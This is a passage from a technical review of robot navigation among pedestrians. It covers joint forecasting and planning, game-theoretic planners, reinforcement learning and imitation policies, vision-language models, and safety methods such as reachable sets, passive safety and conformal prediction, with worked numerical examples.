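p(x) = P(\psi_x)\; p_{\psi_x}(x)
$$

where ψ_x is the set of passing sides in *x*, *P* is the probability of choosing those sides, and *p*_ψ describes how paths vary once the sides are fixed. Each factor has its own learned weights. The weights for the choice of side can capture a local habit of keeping right, or a reluctance to walk through the middle of a group.

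The separation also makes the learning feasible. To estimate the expected feature totals, the software starts with one combination of paths and changes it little by little. To switch from passing on the left to passing on the right, it would have to go through combinations in which the two people collide. These have almost no probability, so it would hardly ever switch. Sampling each side separately avoids this, but there can be many possible choices. If the robot can pass each of ten people on either side, there are 1,024, so the software considers only the shortest routes and the pairs of walkers who come close to each other.

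The model was trained mainly on an hour of recordings of four people who read newspaper articles at different spots in a room and, at a signal, all walked to the next spot. In a test, ten people each watched 40 animated encounters and guessed whether they came from people or from a program. They judged 79 percent of the real encounters to be human, compared with 68 percent of those from the model and 35 percent of those from the social force model.

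The researchers also compared the method with a planner that assumed constant velocity. They recorded two pedestrians avoiding a third in a hallway, then let each method control the third. The constant-velocity planner had to plan for a clearance of 0.8 meters to keep an acceptable distance, because the pedestrians did not always walk straight. With that setting it found no path in 60 percent of the time steps and averaged 0.27 m/s. The joint model always found a path and averaged 0.56 m/s. Its smallest distance from a pedestrian was 0.34 meters, similar to the constant-velocity planner's 0.38 meters.

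This comparison favors the joint model, which predicts that people will make room, because the two recorded pedestrians had already done so for the real third person. The test covers ten hallway encounters and can't show whether people would make room for a robot.

On a real robotic wheelchair, the model predicted that two people walking side by side would separate, and they did. In another run, the wheelchair and a pedestrian approached an obstacle from opposite directions, and the pedestrian kept to the side the wheelchair had planned to take. The wheelchair, replanning five times a second, updated its prediction and gave way. These demonstrations did not measure how often the wheelchair would fail.

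Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, also learn one cost function for everyone, but theirs accounts for the time to a collision as well as closeness. The cost rises as that time shrinks, because people avoid one another by anticipating collisions. Learning from 22 short scenes in a shopping mall took less than ten minutes. In 99 scenes from the ETH recording, constant-velocity forecasts produced 38 collisions, while one learned version produced four and the other none. The real pedestrians had two by the same definition. Gonon and Billard also tried their method on a robotic wheelchair among pedestrians, but judged it only by how appropriate its movements looked.

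### A separate cost for each person

A shared cost function treats everyone as weighing arriving quickly against keeping their distance in the same way. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) lets each pedestrian have different weights, so one person can be in a hurry and another cautious. The algorithm adjusts one person's weights, predicts how everyone would walk given all the current weights, and moves on to the next person, repeating this until the predictions match the recordings.

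Most people walk nearly straight at a steady speed, which caused a mathematical problem. The calculation depends on how quickly a person's cost in the model rises when they leave their path, and straight walking provides almost no information about that. Chandra and colleagues made the calculation work, with some loss of accuracy, by adjusting the model's estimate of how random people's choices are.

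On recordings from a busy campus intersection, the forecasts had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.26 meters, compared with 0.40 for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with one shared cost function and 0.29 for the best of the neural predictors tested, which included Trajectron++. On the ETH/UCY datasets, where people interact less, the ADE was 0.23 meters. This was slightly worse than the 0.21 of the best neural predictors, but less than half the 0.50 of IRL with a shared cost function.

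The intersection result deserves some caution because its 500 scenes are all combinations of only 20 recorded tracks, five in each direction. The people in a scene may not have walked there at the same time, and if they did not, the scene contains no real reactions for the model to learn. The study also tested only forecasts, without a robot.

### Planning as a game

Kretzschmar's group assume that people try to let everyone reach their destination comfortably, and note that this assumption would fail in an evacuation. Game-theoretic models instead give each walker their own costs, which depend on what the others do. The planner then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody can do better by changing only their own plan.

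Suppose the robot and a man reach a narrow gap at the same moment. Each receives a penalty of 1 for waiting, 0 for going through alone, and 10 for going at the same time as the other. The table lists the robot's penalty first.

| | Man goes | Man waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | 10, 10 | 0, 1 |
| **Robot waits** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equilibria with definite actions, one where the robot goes and the man waits, and one where the man goes and the robot waits. In both, neither can gain by switching alone. But the robot can't tell from the table which one the man has in mind. If it settles on the first and he settles on the second, they both go.

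One response is to let the robot move first in the calculation. It predicts the man's best reply to each of its own actions and chooses the action that suits it best given that reply:

$$
\min_{u_R} J_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} J_H(u_R, u_H)
$$

Here *J_R* and *J_H* are the costs to the robot and the human, and *u_R* and *u_H* are their actions. This Stackelberg equilibrium includes people's reactions in the robot's optimization. It is generally easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium, but it can make the robot aggressive. In the table, the man's best reply is to wait if the robot goes, so the robot always goes.

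Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, consider expecting definite actions from people too assertive. They use mixed strategies, which give each walker a probability for each action. In an example with two walkers, where colliding has a penalty of 10 and waiting a penalty of 1, the mixed equilibrium has each walker going 10 percent of the time. The expected penalty for going is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as for waiting. The walkers collide 1 percent of the time, but both wait 81 percent of the time, so mutual caution can also produce a standoff.

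Sun's group reduces this problem by modeling walking as a game. Gaussian processes give each walker a starting distribution over the paths they would take if left alone. The software repeatedly updates everyone's distribution to lower the expected risk of collision while staying close to the original one. The group proves that these updates reach the game's global Nash equilibrium. The result is a plan for the robot and a forecast for the people that still includes some chance that a person won't give way.

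The planner runs in real time on a low-power computer, and the researchers demonstrated it among people on a four-legged robot using only its own sensors. In simulations and on pedestrian recordings, it was safer and more efficient than the other methods they tested, and on the recordings it matched human performance. Sun and colleagues also criticize earlier joint models for assuming cooperation. A model that assumes everyone shares one objective plans for people much as a central controller would plan for a fleet of robots.

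Work from 2025 and 2026 has done more to clarify the limits of the approach than to show that it helps robots in crowds. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) observes that most fast methods for computing Nash equilibria rely on models too simple for real robots. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) uses a generalized equilibrium, in which other people's plans affect both which actions are available to each person and how good those actions are for them. This suits congestion, where someone standing in a doorway stops everyone else from going through.

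*Physics of anticipatory active matter, with application to crowd dynamics* (2026) builds its model from how walkers anticipate one another, without assuming that they play a game. The model produces a Nash equilibrium only in the special case where random variation disappears and everyone infers the others' paths perfectly. Real pedestrians meet neither condition, so an equilibrium is at best an approximation of how they walk.

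According to the same work, the computation usually grows exponentially with the number of walkers. In an example from *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020), each person can move in one of eight directions at every step, so five people taking three steps have about 35 trillion possible combinations of paths. Practical planners therefore limit the number of people they consider, sample only some of the paths, or accept a solution that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall.

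### When people do not make room

The main objection to all these methods is that people may not yield when the robot expects them to. They may not have seen it, may be unable to move quickly, or may want to see what it does. In the cafeteria, one customer noticed that the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept moving to stay in front of it. ORCA has the same weakness. Trautman and colleagues dropped a related method because it did so badly in the cafeteria. With noisy tracks, that method failed to respond even to a single person walking straight at the robot.

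If a pedestrian doesn't yield as predicted, the robot can replan, as Kretzschmar's wheelchair did when the pedestrian insisted on one side. Whether it can do so in time depends on distance and speed. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s and a person walking toward it at a normal pace approach each other at about 1.8 m/s. From three meters apart, the robot has about 1.6 seconds to recognize that the person isn't yielding and to move. In the cafeteria, an operator could also stop the robot, but a robot working alone needs another means of stopping.

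The second reply is to let the shares of yielding be unequal. Trautman and Patel give every walker a "flexibility", meaning a willingness to compromise, and measure it by the spread of that person's forecast. Their planner looks for the combination of paths that maximizes

$$
\sum_i \log(\text{no-collision term})_i \;-\; \tfrac12 (x_R-\mu_R)^\top \Sigma_R^{-1}(x_R-\mu_R) \;-\; \sum_i \tfrac12 (x_i-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1}(x_i-\mu_i)
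$$

where μ is the path each walker would prefer, *x* is the path they take, and Σ is the flexibility. Leaving the preferred path is cheap for someone with a large Σ and expensive for someone with a small one.

Suppose the robot and a man have to move apart by a total of 0.9 meters to pass. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2 meters, each moves 0.45 meters. If the robot's standard deviation is 0.4 meters instead, its variance is four times his, so it moves 0.72 meters and he moves 0.18. Engineers could therefore make a robot give way more by assigning it a larger standard deviation than the people around it.

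However, the spread of a forecast measures how uncertain the robot is about a person, not how willing that person is to move. Someone who walks in a straight line while reading a message has a narrow forecast, so the robot correctly does most of the avoiding. If that person drifts from side to side, the forecast is wide, and the robot mistakes the drifting for willingness to move. Trautman and Patel call their model of flexibility impoverished and say it is unclear how to measure flexibility as it changes during an encounter.

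They tested the planner in 242 runs on the busiest part of the ETH recording, each time removing one pedestrian and having the planner take that person's place. In the 181 shorter runs, the planner came within 21 centimeters of someone 5 percent of the time. The dynamic window approach did so 24 percent of the time, and the real pedestrians never did. The planner's path was at least a quarter longer than the pedestrian's in 1 percent of these runs, compared with 48 percent for the dynamic window approach. In the 61 longer runs, the planner came within 21 centimeters of someone 8 percent of the time, and the pedestrians did so 5 percent of the time.

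The recorded people could not react to the planner, so these runs can't show how people and a robot would share the work of avoiding each other. Trautman and Patel regard tests like this as a way to rule methods out, and stress that they had not yet tried theirs in the real world. They still preferred recordings to simulated crowds, whose walkers they consider too flexible. A simpler version of their planner, which only sampled paths at random, had no collisions in simulation but was unsafe in 17 percent of the shorter runs on the recording.

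## Training the robot's behavior directly

Predictors are trained to match recorded tracks, but the robot's goal is to cross the room without bothering anyone. Some researchers therefore skip the explicit forecast and directly train a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns the robot's observations into a speed and a direction. The robot can learn a policy by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, or by imitating people.

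Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) argue in *DR-MPC* that with RL a robot can learn efficient and safe behavior without a model of human motion, while joint planners fail when their model is inaccurate. A learned policy is also faster to run because it does most of its computing during training, whereas planning everyone's paths together takes longer as the crowd grows. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) used a learned policy to free robots that had frozen.

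### Learning by trial and error

Training usually takes place in a simulated crowd, since a robot that starts out moving at random would be dangerous among people. The classic example is SARL, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*. The robot observes its own speed, its distance to the goal, and the position, velocity and size of each person, but not where anyone is heading. After every step it receives the reward

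$$
R = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (collision)} \\ -0.1 + d/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{if the robot reaches its goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

where *d* is the smallest gap, in meters, between the robot and any person during that step. The reward ignores everything beyond 20 centimeters, although Hall's intimate zone alone extends to 45.

Later rewards count for less, which affects how much risk the robot accepts. At a preferred speed of 1 m/s, each second of delay multiplies the reward for arriving by 0.9, so arriving after 8 seconds is worth 0.43 and arriving after 10 seconds is worth 0.35. Four seconds into a run, the robot might have to choose between waiting for a man to pass, which means arriving after 10 seconds, and cutting in front of him to arrive after 8. A collision at that point subtracts 0.16 and ends the run, so the robot also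 loses the 0.43 for arriving. Cutting in gives the higher average reward whenever the chance of a collision is below about 14 percent. This tolerance follows from the reward settings, and probably nobody chose it deliberately.

SARL's network learns the value of each situation, which is the total future reward the robot can expect from it. The robot compares 80 actions (five speeds in 16 directions) and picks the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and value of the resulting situation. SARL first learned by imitating a robot that used ORCA in 3,000 runs, then trained for about ten hours on 10,000 runs of its own.

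To work out where an action leads, the robot needs people's positions one step later. The simulator provides these positions during training, but a real robot needs a prediction model to estimate them. SARL therefore still needs a forecast, but only one step ahead.

### From CADRL to raw laser scans

SARL's predecessor CADRL (2017) learned to estimate how well an encounter with one person would go. With several people nearby, it scored each action by its worst single encounter, ignoring the others, and chose the action with the best score. Another method, LSTM-RL, fed each person's state into a network from farthest to nearest, so that the nearest had the most influence. But distance alone doesn't determine who matters most, since someone three meters away and heading for the robot matters more than someone one meter away and walking off.

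SARL handles this with attention. For each neighbor, the network computes a score from that person's state and the average of the crowd, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. If the person walking off scores 0 and the person approaching scores 2, their weights are 12 and 88 percent.

Later networks also track how a scene changes over time. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) used such a network in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and moved their policy from the simulator to a real TurtleBot 2i, a small wheeled robot. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) reintroduced explicit predictions of pedestrian motion, on the grounds that policies without them can be shortsighted.

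Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, train a network that turns several consecutive laser scans directly into a speed and a turning rate, without tracking people. A laser scanner at ankle height detects a person as two separate legs and misses the shoe, which sticks out 20 to 30 centimeters in front of the ankle. Their simulator therefore gives every pedestrian two feet that step in turn. Training takes less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, and the policy ran on a TurtleBot 4 without retraining. The training also explicitly rewards yielding, so that the robot learns to stop and wait when someone is very close.

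### The pedestrians inside the simulator

A simulator needs a pedestrian model to move its crowd, and the robot learns whatever behavior works with that model. CrowdNav, the simulator built for SARL, moves people with ORCA, which makes them cooperate to avoid collisions, so a robot does well by driving straight at them. Han and colleagues describe the resulting robots as "dangerously aggressive".

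The usual fix is to make the robot invisible to the simulated people. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) does this so that the robot can't exploit their cooperation. Its simulation puts 20 pedestrians in 144 square meters, a density of 0.14 people per square meter, which is slightly below that of the least crowded ETH/UCY scene. Han's group objects that an invisible robot never learns how its actions affect people and so is no better off than a planner that uses separate forecasts. They kept their robot visible and penalized it for making people change speed or direction. Bringing someone who is walking at 1.34 m/s to a halt incurs a penalty of 7.5, which is half the collision penalty and equal to the reward for 1.5 meters of progress.

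Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues made the broadest comparison of simulated pedestrians (*A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction, 2026). They trained CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL among people who followed ORCA, social forces, or a "headed" social force model that limits sideways and backward walking. Using three sets of training scenarios, they produced 27 policies and tested each one with all three pedestrian models and crowds of 5 to 25 people.

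For SARL, the pedestrian model in training affected the results more than the one in testing. Robots trained with ORCA kept the least personal space and moved the most jerkily, especially in dense crowds. Training with social forces made them more cautious, and training with the headed model gave the shortest and fastest trips. The simulated pedestrians couldn't see the robot during training, so the ORCA-trained robots can't have learned to exploit people yielding. Van Der Meer and colleagues suggest instead that ORCA crowds are too easy and leave the robot unprepared for more complex behavior.

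SARL succeeded in nearly all of those tests, and its few failures were timeouts, not collisions. But in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained SARL with ORCA pedestrians and tested it with a mixture of three types, one of which walked straight ahead without avoiding anyone. The robot collided in 26 percent of the runs. About a third of these pedestrians did not avoid the robot, whereas all of those in the other study's tests did, which probably explains much of the gap. A high success rate in simulation therefore depends partly on how readily the simulated pedestrians avoid the robot.

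Pohland's group responded by training with more varied simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian has a deviation ρ, and its movement is a mixture of the ORCA choice, with weight 1 − ρ, and a random one, with weight ρ. Very erratic pedestrians made learning difficult, so the researchers raised the largest ρ from 0 to 0.5 in stages. The network estimates each person's ρ from their past movements, and the reward encourages the robot to keep a gap of 0.2 + ρ meters. The gap is 20 centimeters for someone who follows ORCA exactly and 70 centimeters for someone with a ρ of 0.5.

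These changes cut collisions from 153 to 28, with little change in travel time. The varied training alone cut them to 39, so most of the benefit came from the simulated people. Keeping a larger distance from everyone was not a substitute, because the robot then often ran out of time. The full version still collided in 11 percent of the runs.

*NavIsaacLab* (2026) simulates pedestrians with a model trained on data instead of hand-written rules. This should make the crowd more realistic, but if the data contain no robots, the simulated people still won't show how real people react to a robot.

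### Copying people

In imitation learning, the network receives what a demonstrator observed and learns to do what the demonstrator did, so it needs no simulated crowd or reward. Footage of people walking is plentiful, and the CityWalker policy was trained on many such videos from the web. Daulatabad (2024), in *Learning Strategies For Successful Crowd Navigation*, doubts that people's behavior toward each other carries over to robots, and argues for learning from actual encounters between people and robots.

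Recordings of remotely driven robots, such as the 138 drives in the SCAND data set, meet that objection. Evidence also suggests that human drivers are worth copying. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), surveyed pedestrians found a remote-controlled robot more comfortable to walk near than the same robot steered by either of two force-based controllers. Their ratings suggest that this was because it moved more smoothly.

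Matching a driver's recorded path is a weak test of a policy. *G2-Nav* compares its system with CityWalker on 83 SCAND drives. On average, CityWalker's planned paths were 0.60 meters from the driver's and G2-Nav's were 0.55 meters away. Each system then drove a real robot through a crowded 150-meter campus corridor six times. With CityWalker, a supervisor had to step in 15 times to prevent a collision and 9 times to keep the robot out of a car park, while G2-Nav needed no interventions. Many of CityWalker's close calls involved small fixtures on the wall, not people.

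Comparing the robot's path with the driver's also penalizes caution. G2-Nav came closer to the driver's path (0.48 meters) when the researchers switched off its emergency check, because the driver knew who was coming and didn't need to brake.

### Reading the social situation

A reward based on distance does not teach a robot that it is rude to walk between two people who are talking. Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can answer questions about a picture, might supply that knowledge. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, the software draws three to six collision-free paths on the camera image, and a vision-language model chooses the most socially acceptable one.

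The researchers tested a legged robot in four staged scenes: two people talking as they walked, a photographer and subject, a queue at a vending machine, and someone on a ladder wiping a glass wall. They ran each method three times per scene. For two of the scenes, the table shows the average time in seconds to reach the goal and the time spent in the zone the robot should have avoided. Runs lasted at most 90 seconds.

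| Method | Ladder: time | Ladder: in zone | Talking: time | Talking: in zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model picks a path | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Model scores only the next action | 32.2 | 0.7 | 90 | 0 |
| RL in a simulated crowd | 29.1 | 5.7 | 90 | 0 |
| Imitation (ViNT) | 46.2 | 12.3 | 47.1 | 1.4 |

The RL policy from the 2022 work on human intentions hit the ladder. It avoided the people talking, but then turned sharply away and never reached its goal. Each scene had only three runs, and the researchers designed the scenes around the kind of judgment their method makes.

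Response time is the main obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose good paths but was too slow, so the researchers used it to label 4,851 images and trained a smaller model on its choices. That model still runs on a separate server. Because the scene changes before the answer arrives, the robot follows the current path most similar to the chosen one, and a modified version of ORCA handles nearby pedestrians. In *E-SocialNav*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026) also trained a small model to save time, and it produced more socially compliant behavior than larger models not trained for the task.

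G2-Nav's model took 1.5 seconds to respond on a local computer and 4 seconds online. G2-Nav used the online version in the corridor. A pedestrian at normal walking pace covers 5.4 meters in 4 seconds, so the model only scores people and objects, from −1 (follow this person) to 5 (critical to avoid), and does not steer. The cost map keeps updating in the meantime, and anyone the model has not yet scored gets a 3. In replayed recordings, the system kept 82 percent of the model's benefit with a 4-second delay. The emergency check activated about 20 times an hour in the corridor.

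The same team also tested the path-picking method in the corridor, where the supervisor had to step in 21 times over six runs. They used the 4-second online model instead of the method's own faster one, so the result mostly shows how much slow answers hurt its performance. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) calls linking this kind of reasoning to real-time control a fundamental challenge.

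Some mistakes would remain even if the models answered faster. The path-picking model works from a single image, so it can miss the end of a queue that extends out of view. G2-Nav's model may give every object the same score, which makes the robot too cautious.

### Adding a learned correction to a conventional controller

Trained policies are hard to inspect because they have no separate forecast to check after a near miss. Jafari's group adds that standard learned policies lack the explicit mathematical structure needed to prove that a robot's motion stays stable. The group did prove this for its own force-based controllers.

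A compromise is to keep a conventional controller and learn only a correction. In Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation*, the robot adds a learned velocity to the one its social force controller recommends. In simulations with five pedestrians who also followed social forces, success rose from 80.6 to 98.8 percent. The learning needs little enough computation to run on the robot itself, so the robot can keep adapting to the people it meets. But the simulated training took 100,000 runs, equivalent to about 230 hours of driving, which is far more than a robot could practice in a real building before being put to use.

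Han's group needed only 3.75 hours of data from a real robot, which met up to four people at a time. Their robot blends two commands:

$$
a = \alpha\, a_{\text{learned}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{MPC}}
$$

The weight α starts near zero, so the robot at first follows its path using MPC, then learns when to depart from it. Over six test loops, this robot had 0.3 close calls with people per loop. Over six loops each, a policy of the same design trained in simulation had 0.5, and a version of that policy adjusted for real-world delays and acceleration limits had 0.7. These differences are too small to mean much. The clear difference was in how often each left the permitted corridor. The simulator-trained policy did so 3.2 times per loop, the adjusted version 1.5 times, and the robot trained on real data never. Most of the transfer problem in this experiment therefore came from delays and steering,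 not from unrealistic pedestrians. The participants knew the robot and nobody deliberately blocked it, which made the test easier.

A learned correction speeds up training but doesn't make the resulting behavior provably safe. When α reaches 1, the robot ignores the conventional controller completely. Jafari and colleagues point out that a formal safety guarantee requires an additional mechanism, such as a filter that checks each command before the robot carries it out.

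## Planning for predictions that turn out wrong

Such a filter has to work out where people might go without relying on the model that chose the command, because its purpose is to catch that model's failures. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) argue in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* that these failures are unavoidable, since no model of people covers every movement a robot will eventually encounter. For example, a woman may be walking to a place the robot doesn't know about, or around a spill its sensors missed. Refitting the model on the spot helps only a little, because the robot gets too little data on any one person.

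Robots that plan for wrong predictions still use forecasts to find an efficient path. They then check whether the path is safe with a separate calculation, which is meant to hold even when the forecast is wrong. The most cautious versions of this calculation allow for every place a person could physically reach, while the least cautious measure how wrong past forecasts were and leave that much room.

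### Every place a person could reach

A reachable set contains every place a person could be at a given moment. If the robot assumes only a top speed, the set is a circle around the person's current position, with a radius equal to the top speed times the elapsed time. The robot doesn't need to guess where anyone is heading. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, who work on cars, point out that a plan that avoids these sets stays safe even when people don't follow the most likely forecast.

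The circles grow quickly. At a top speed of 2.0 m/s, about the speed at which people switch from walking to running, each covers 12.6 square meters after one second and 50 after two. Suppose five people are in a room ten meters square, a third as crowded as the emptiest ETH/UCY scene. Their circles have a combined area of 63 square meters after one second and match the area of the floor after 1.3 seconds. The circles overlap and extend past the walls, so some gaps last a little longer. But after 4.8 seconds, a common prediction horizon, a person who started in the middle of the room could be anywhere in it.

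Liu, Roehm and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, shrink the sets by using each person's current velocity. Someone walking briskly forward can't be two meters behind the starting point a second later. They assume an acceleration of at most 0.6 m/s², which keeps a person within 0.3 meters of the constant-velocity forecast after one second. Allowing for errors in the measured position and velocity increases that distance to about 0.5 meters, which gives an area of 0.8 square meters, a sixteenth of the original circle's area.

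Liu and colleagues checked their limits on how fast people move and change direction against recordings of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich, looking up to 1.6 seconds ahead. Of 20,084 checks, 241 failed, 229 because the person moved faster than 2.0 m/s and 12 because the person changed direction too quickly. A reachable set, the area a person could get to within these limits, therefore also depends on assumptions about people, though far fewer than a trained predictor makes. Liu and colleagues consider their sets suitable for closed sites such as factories, where rules can stop people from running. On a street, engineers would have to raise the limits, which would make the sets larger. Sets based on a person's measured velocity also can't cover someone hidden behind a corner, so the robot has to assume that somebody could come out at full speed.

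Another way to shrink the sets is to learn them from recordings. According to *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023), conventional sets are so large that one pedestrian on a crossing can hold up two automated cars. The paper instead computes a set for the person's current type of behavior. These sets are only as reliable as the recordings and the robot's judgment of what the person is doing.

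### Stopping before contact

Reachable sets restrict the robot much less if it only has to avoid them until it stops. Engineers call a robot passively safe if it is never moving at the moment of contact. A robot that drives at 1 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s² stops in 0.67 seconds, so it can ignore where people might be after that.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, worked out how much room this takes. The robot may choose a new path and speed up only if its distance *d* from every person satisfies

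$$
d > v\varepsilon + \tfrac12 A\varepsilon^2 + \frac{w^2}{2b} + V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{w}{b}\right), \qquad w = v + A\varepsilon
$$

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *b* its braking deceleration, *A* its maximum acceleration, *V* the person's maximum speed and ε the longest time between two decisions. The robot could reach speed *w* by its next decision. The first two terms are the distance it covers while speeding up, the third is its braking distance from *w*, and the last is how far the person can walk in the meantime.

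With *v* = 1 m/s, *V* = 2 m/s, *A* = *b* = 1.5 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 2.3 meters. About three-quarters of that distance allows for the person's movement, so stronger brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to approach. At 0.3 m/s, the speed used in several of the trials described earlier, the robot needs only 0.9 meters.

Mitsch's group used a theorem prover to show that a robot following this rule never hits anyone while it is moving, whatever path people take, as long as they stay below the top speed. If no new path passes the test, the robot brakes along its current one, which has already passed. The researchers add that a proof can show that the model contains no errors, but not that it is realistic.

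Liu's group simulated three versions of this kind of check with 60 pedestrians walking around a hall. The robot could drive at up to 1.5 m/s. The table gives the robot's average speed in meters per second.

| Assumption about people | With the flow | Across it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed in any direction | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Fixed safety zone from an ISO standard | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
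| Limited change from current velocity | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

No moving robot touched anyone in any run. With the full-speed assumption, which Mitsch's group made, the robot took nearly nine minutes to cover 23 meters against the flow. It was slow partly because its planner treated people as fixed obstacles and mostly slowed down instead of going around them.

Passive safety does not cover what happens after the robot has stopped. A robot that halts 20 centimeters in front of a man walking at normal pace meets the definition, but he may still walk into it or trip over it, with his own motion supplying all the collision energy. Mitsch and colleagues warn that a passively safe robot can "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". Their stricter standard, passive friendly safety, also leaves people room to stop. It adds *V*²/2*b*ₚ + τ*V* to the distance, where *b*ₚ is how hard a person can brake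 and τ is the person's reaction time. If people react within half a second and slow down at 2 m/s², this adds two meters, for a total of 4.3 meters.

Few crowds have that much room. If people were scattered at random at the densities in ETH/UCY, the nearest person would be about a meter away on average, so the robot could rarely drive at 1 m/s. And the added distance protects only people who notice the robot in time.

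### Widening the forecast when it fails

Fisac's group keep an ordinary forecast but have the robot continually estimate how well it explains the person's movements. The forecast widens when the person does something unexpected. It starts from the assumption that people mostly choose good steps toward a goal:

$$
P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}
$$

Here *u* is the person's next step, *x* is the current position, and *Q* is higher for better steps. In the researchers' example, *Q* is minus the distance the person would walk by taking that step and then going straight to the goal. This is the same exponential rule as in maximum-entropy IRL, with an added factor β. When β is 0, all steps are equally likely. When it is large, the person almost always takes the best one. Others interpret β as how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues use it as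 the robot's confidence in its model. After each step, the robot updates its belief *b*(β) with Bayes' rule:

$$
b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x;\beta)\, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x;\beta')\, b(\beta')}
$$

Suppose a woman's goal is four meters ahead, and she can take a one-meter step straight ahead or diagonally to either side. A diagonal step adds 0.37 meters to her walk. If β is 10, she has a 95 percent chance of going straight. If β is 0.05, the three steps are almost equally likely. For simplicity, these probabilities stay the same at every step. The robot starts by giving the two values of β equal probability. She takes three steps straight ahead, then two diagonally to avoid a spill.

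| Steps seen so far | Belief that β = 10 | Forecast that the next step is straight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 64% |
| Three straight | 96% | 93% |
| Then one to the side | 62% | 72% |
| Then another to the side | 11% | 40% |

After only two unexpected steps, the robot's prediction of her next move is nearly a guess. The real system tracks about ten values of β and gradually gives older observations less weight. It can estimate the person's destination at the same time.

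The planner then rejects any path on which the probability of a collision at any single moment exceeds 1 percent. A path with a 0.9 percent probability at each of ten moments therefore passes, although its total risk could be as high as 9 percent. Fisac's group concede that the approximation is optimistic, and rely on replanning to correct it before the robot gets close.

The experiment used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replayed to a simulated quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone), to compare the adaptive method with versions that used fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version kept farther away from them than either fixed version and reached its goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept a similar distance and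 was several seconds faster.

The recorded people could not react to the drone, and each test had only one person. The method also has two limits that a larger trial would not remove. The robot widens its forecast only after an unexpected step, so it has no warning when someone turns directly into its path. Even the widest forecast covers only the movements in the model, standing still or walking at about 1 m/s, so someone who starts to run could leave it at once. A stopping rule with a higher assumed top speed would still cover that person, so confidence estimates work better alongside such a rule than in place of it.

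### Margins taken from past errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a margin around each forecast. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combined it with model predictive control. Suppose engineers measure the forecast error on each of 99 recorded walks kept out of the predictor's training data. For a failure rate of 5 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. A new walk's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the top five places lie beyond the margin.

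With *K* past errors and a failure rate δ, the margin is the *p*-th smallest error, where

$$
p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil
$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The planner keeps the robot that much farther from each predicted position. The guarantee doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve, and it holds for any predictor. A bad predictor simply gets a larger margin.

The margin has to hold at every step of the path. Lindemann and colleagues divide the failure rate by the number of steps, so that the chances of failure at the separate steps add up to no more than the original rate. With 99 past errors and a total rate of 5 percent, the margins are:

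| Steps covered | Failure rate per step | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95th smallest error |
| 2 | 2.5% | 98th smallest |
| 5 | 1% | 99th smallest, which is the largest |
| 20 | 0.25% | None, since at least 399 errors are needed |

The margin also has to hold for everyone nearby at once, so engineers can record the largest prediction error among the people in each scene and set the margin from those errors. Suppose that errors in predicting positions one second ahead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 meters in each direction, and are independent from person to person. The last column of the table below gives the room left for the robot's path on each side of a person in the middle of a four-meter-wide corridor, if the person and the robot are each half a meter wide.

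| Margin must hold for | Margin | Room on each side |
|---|---|---|
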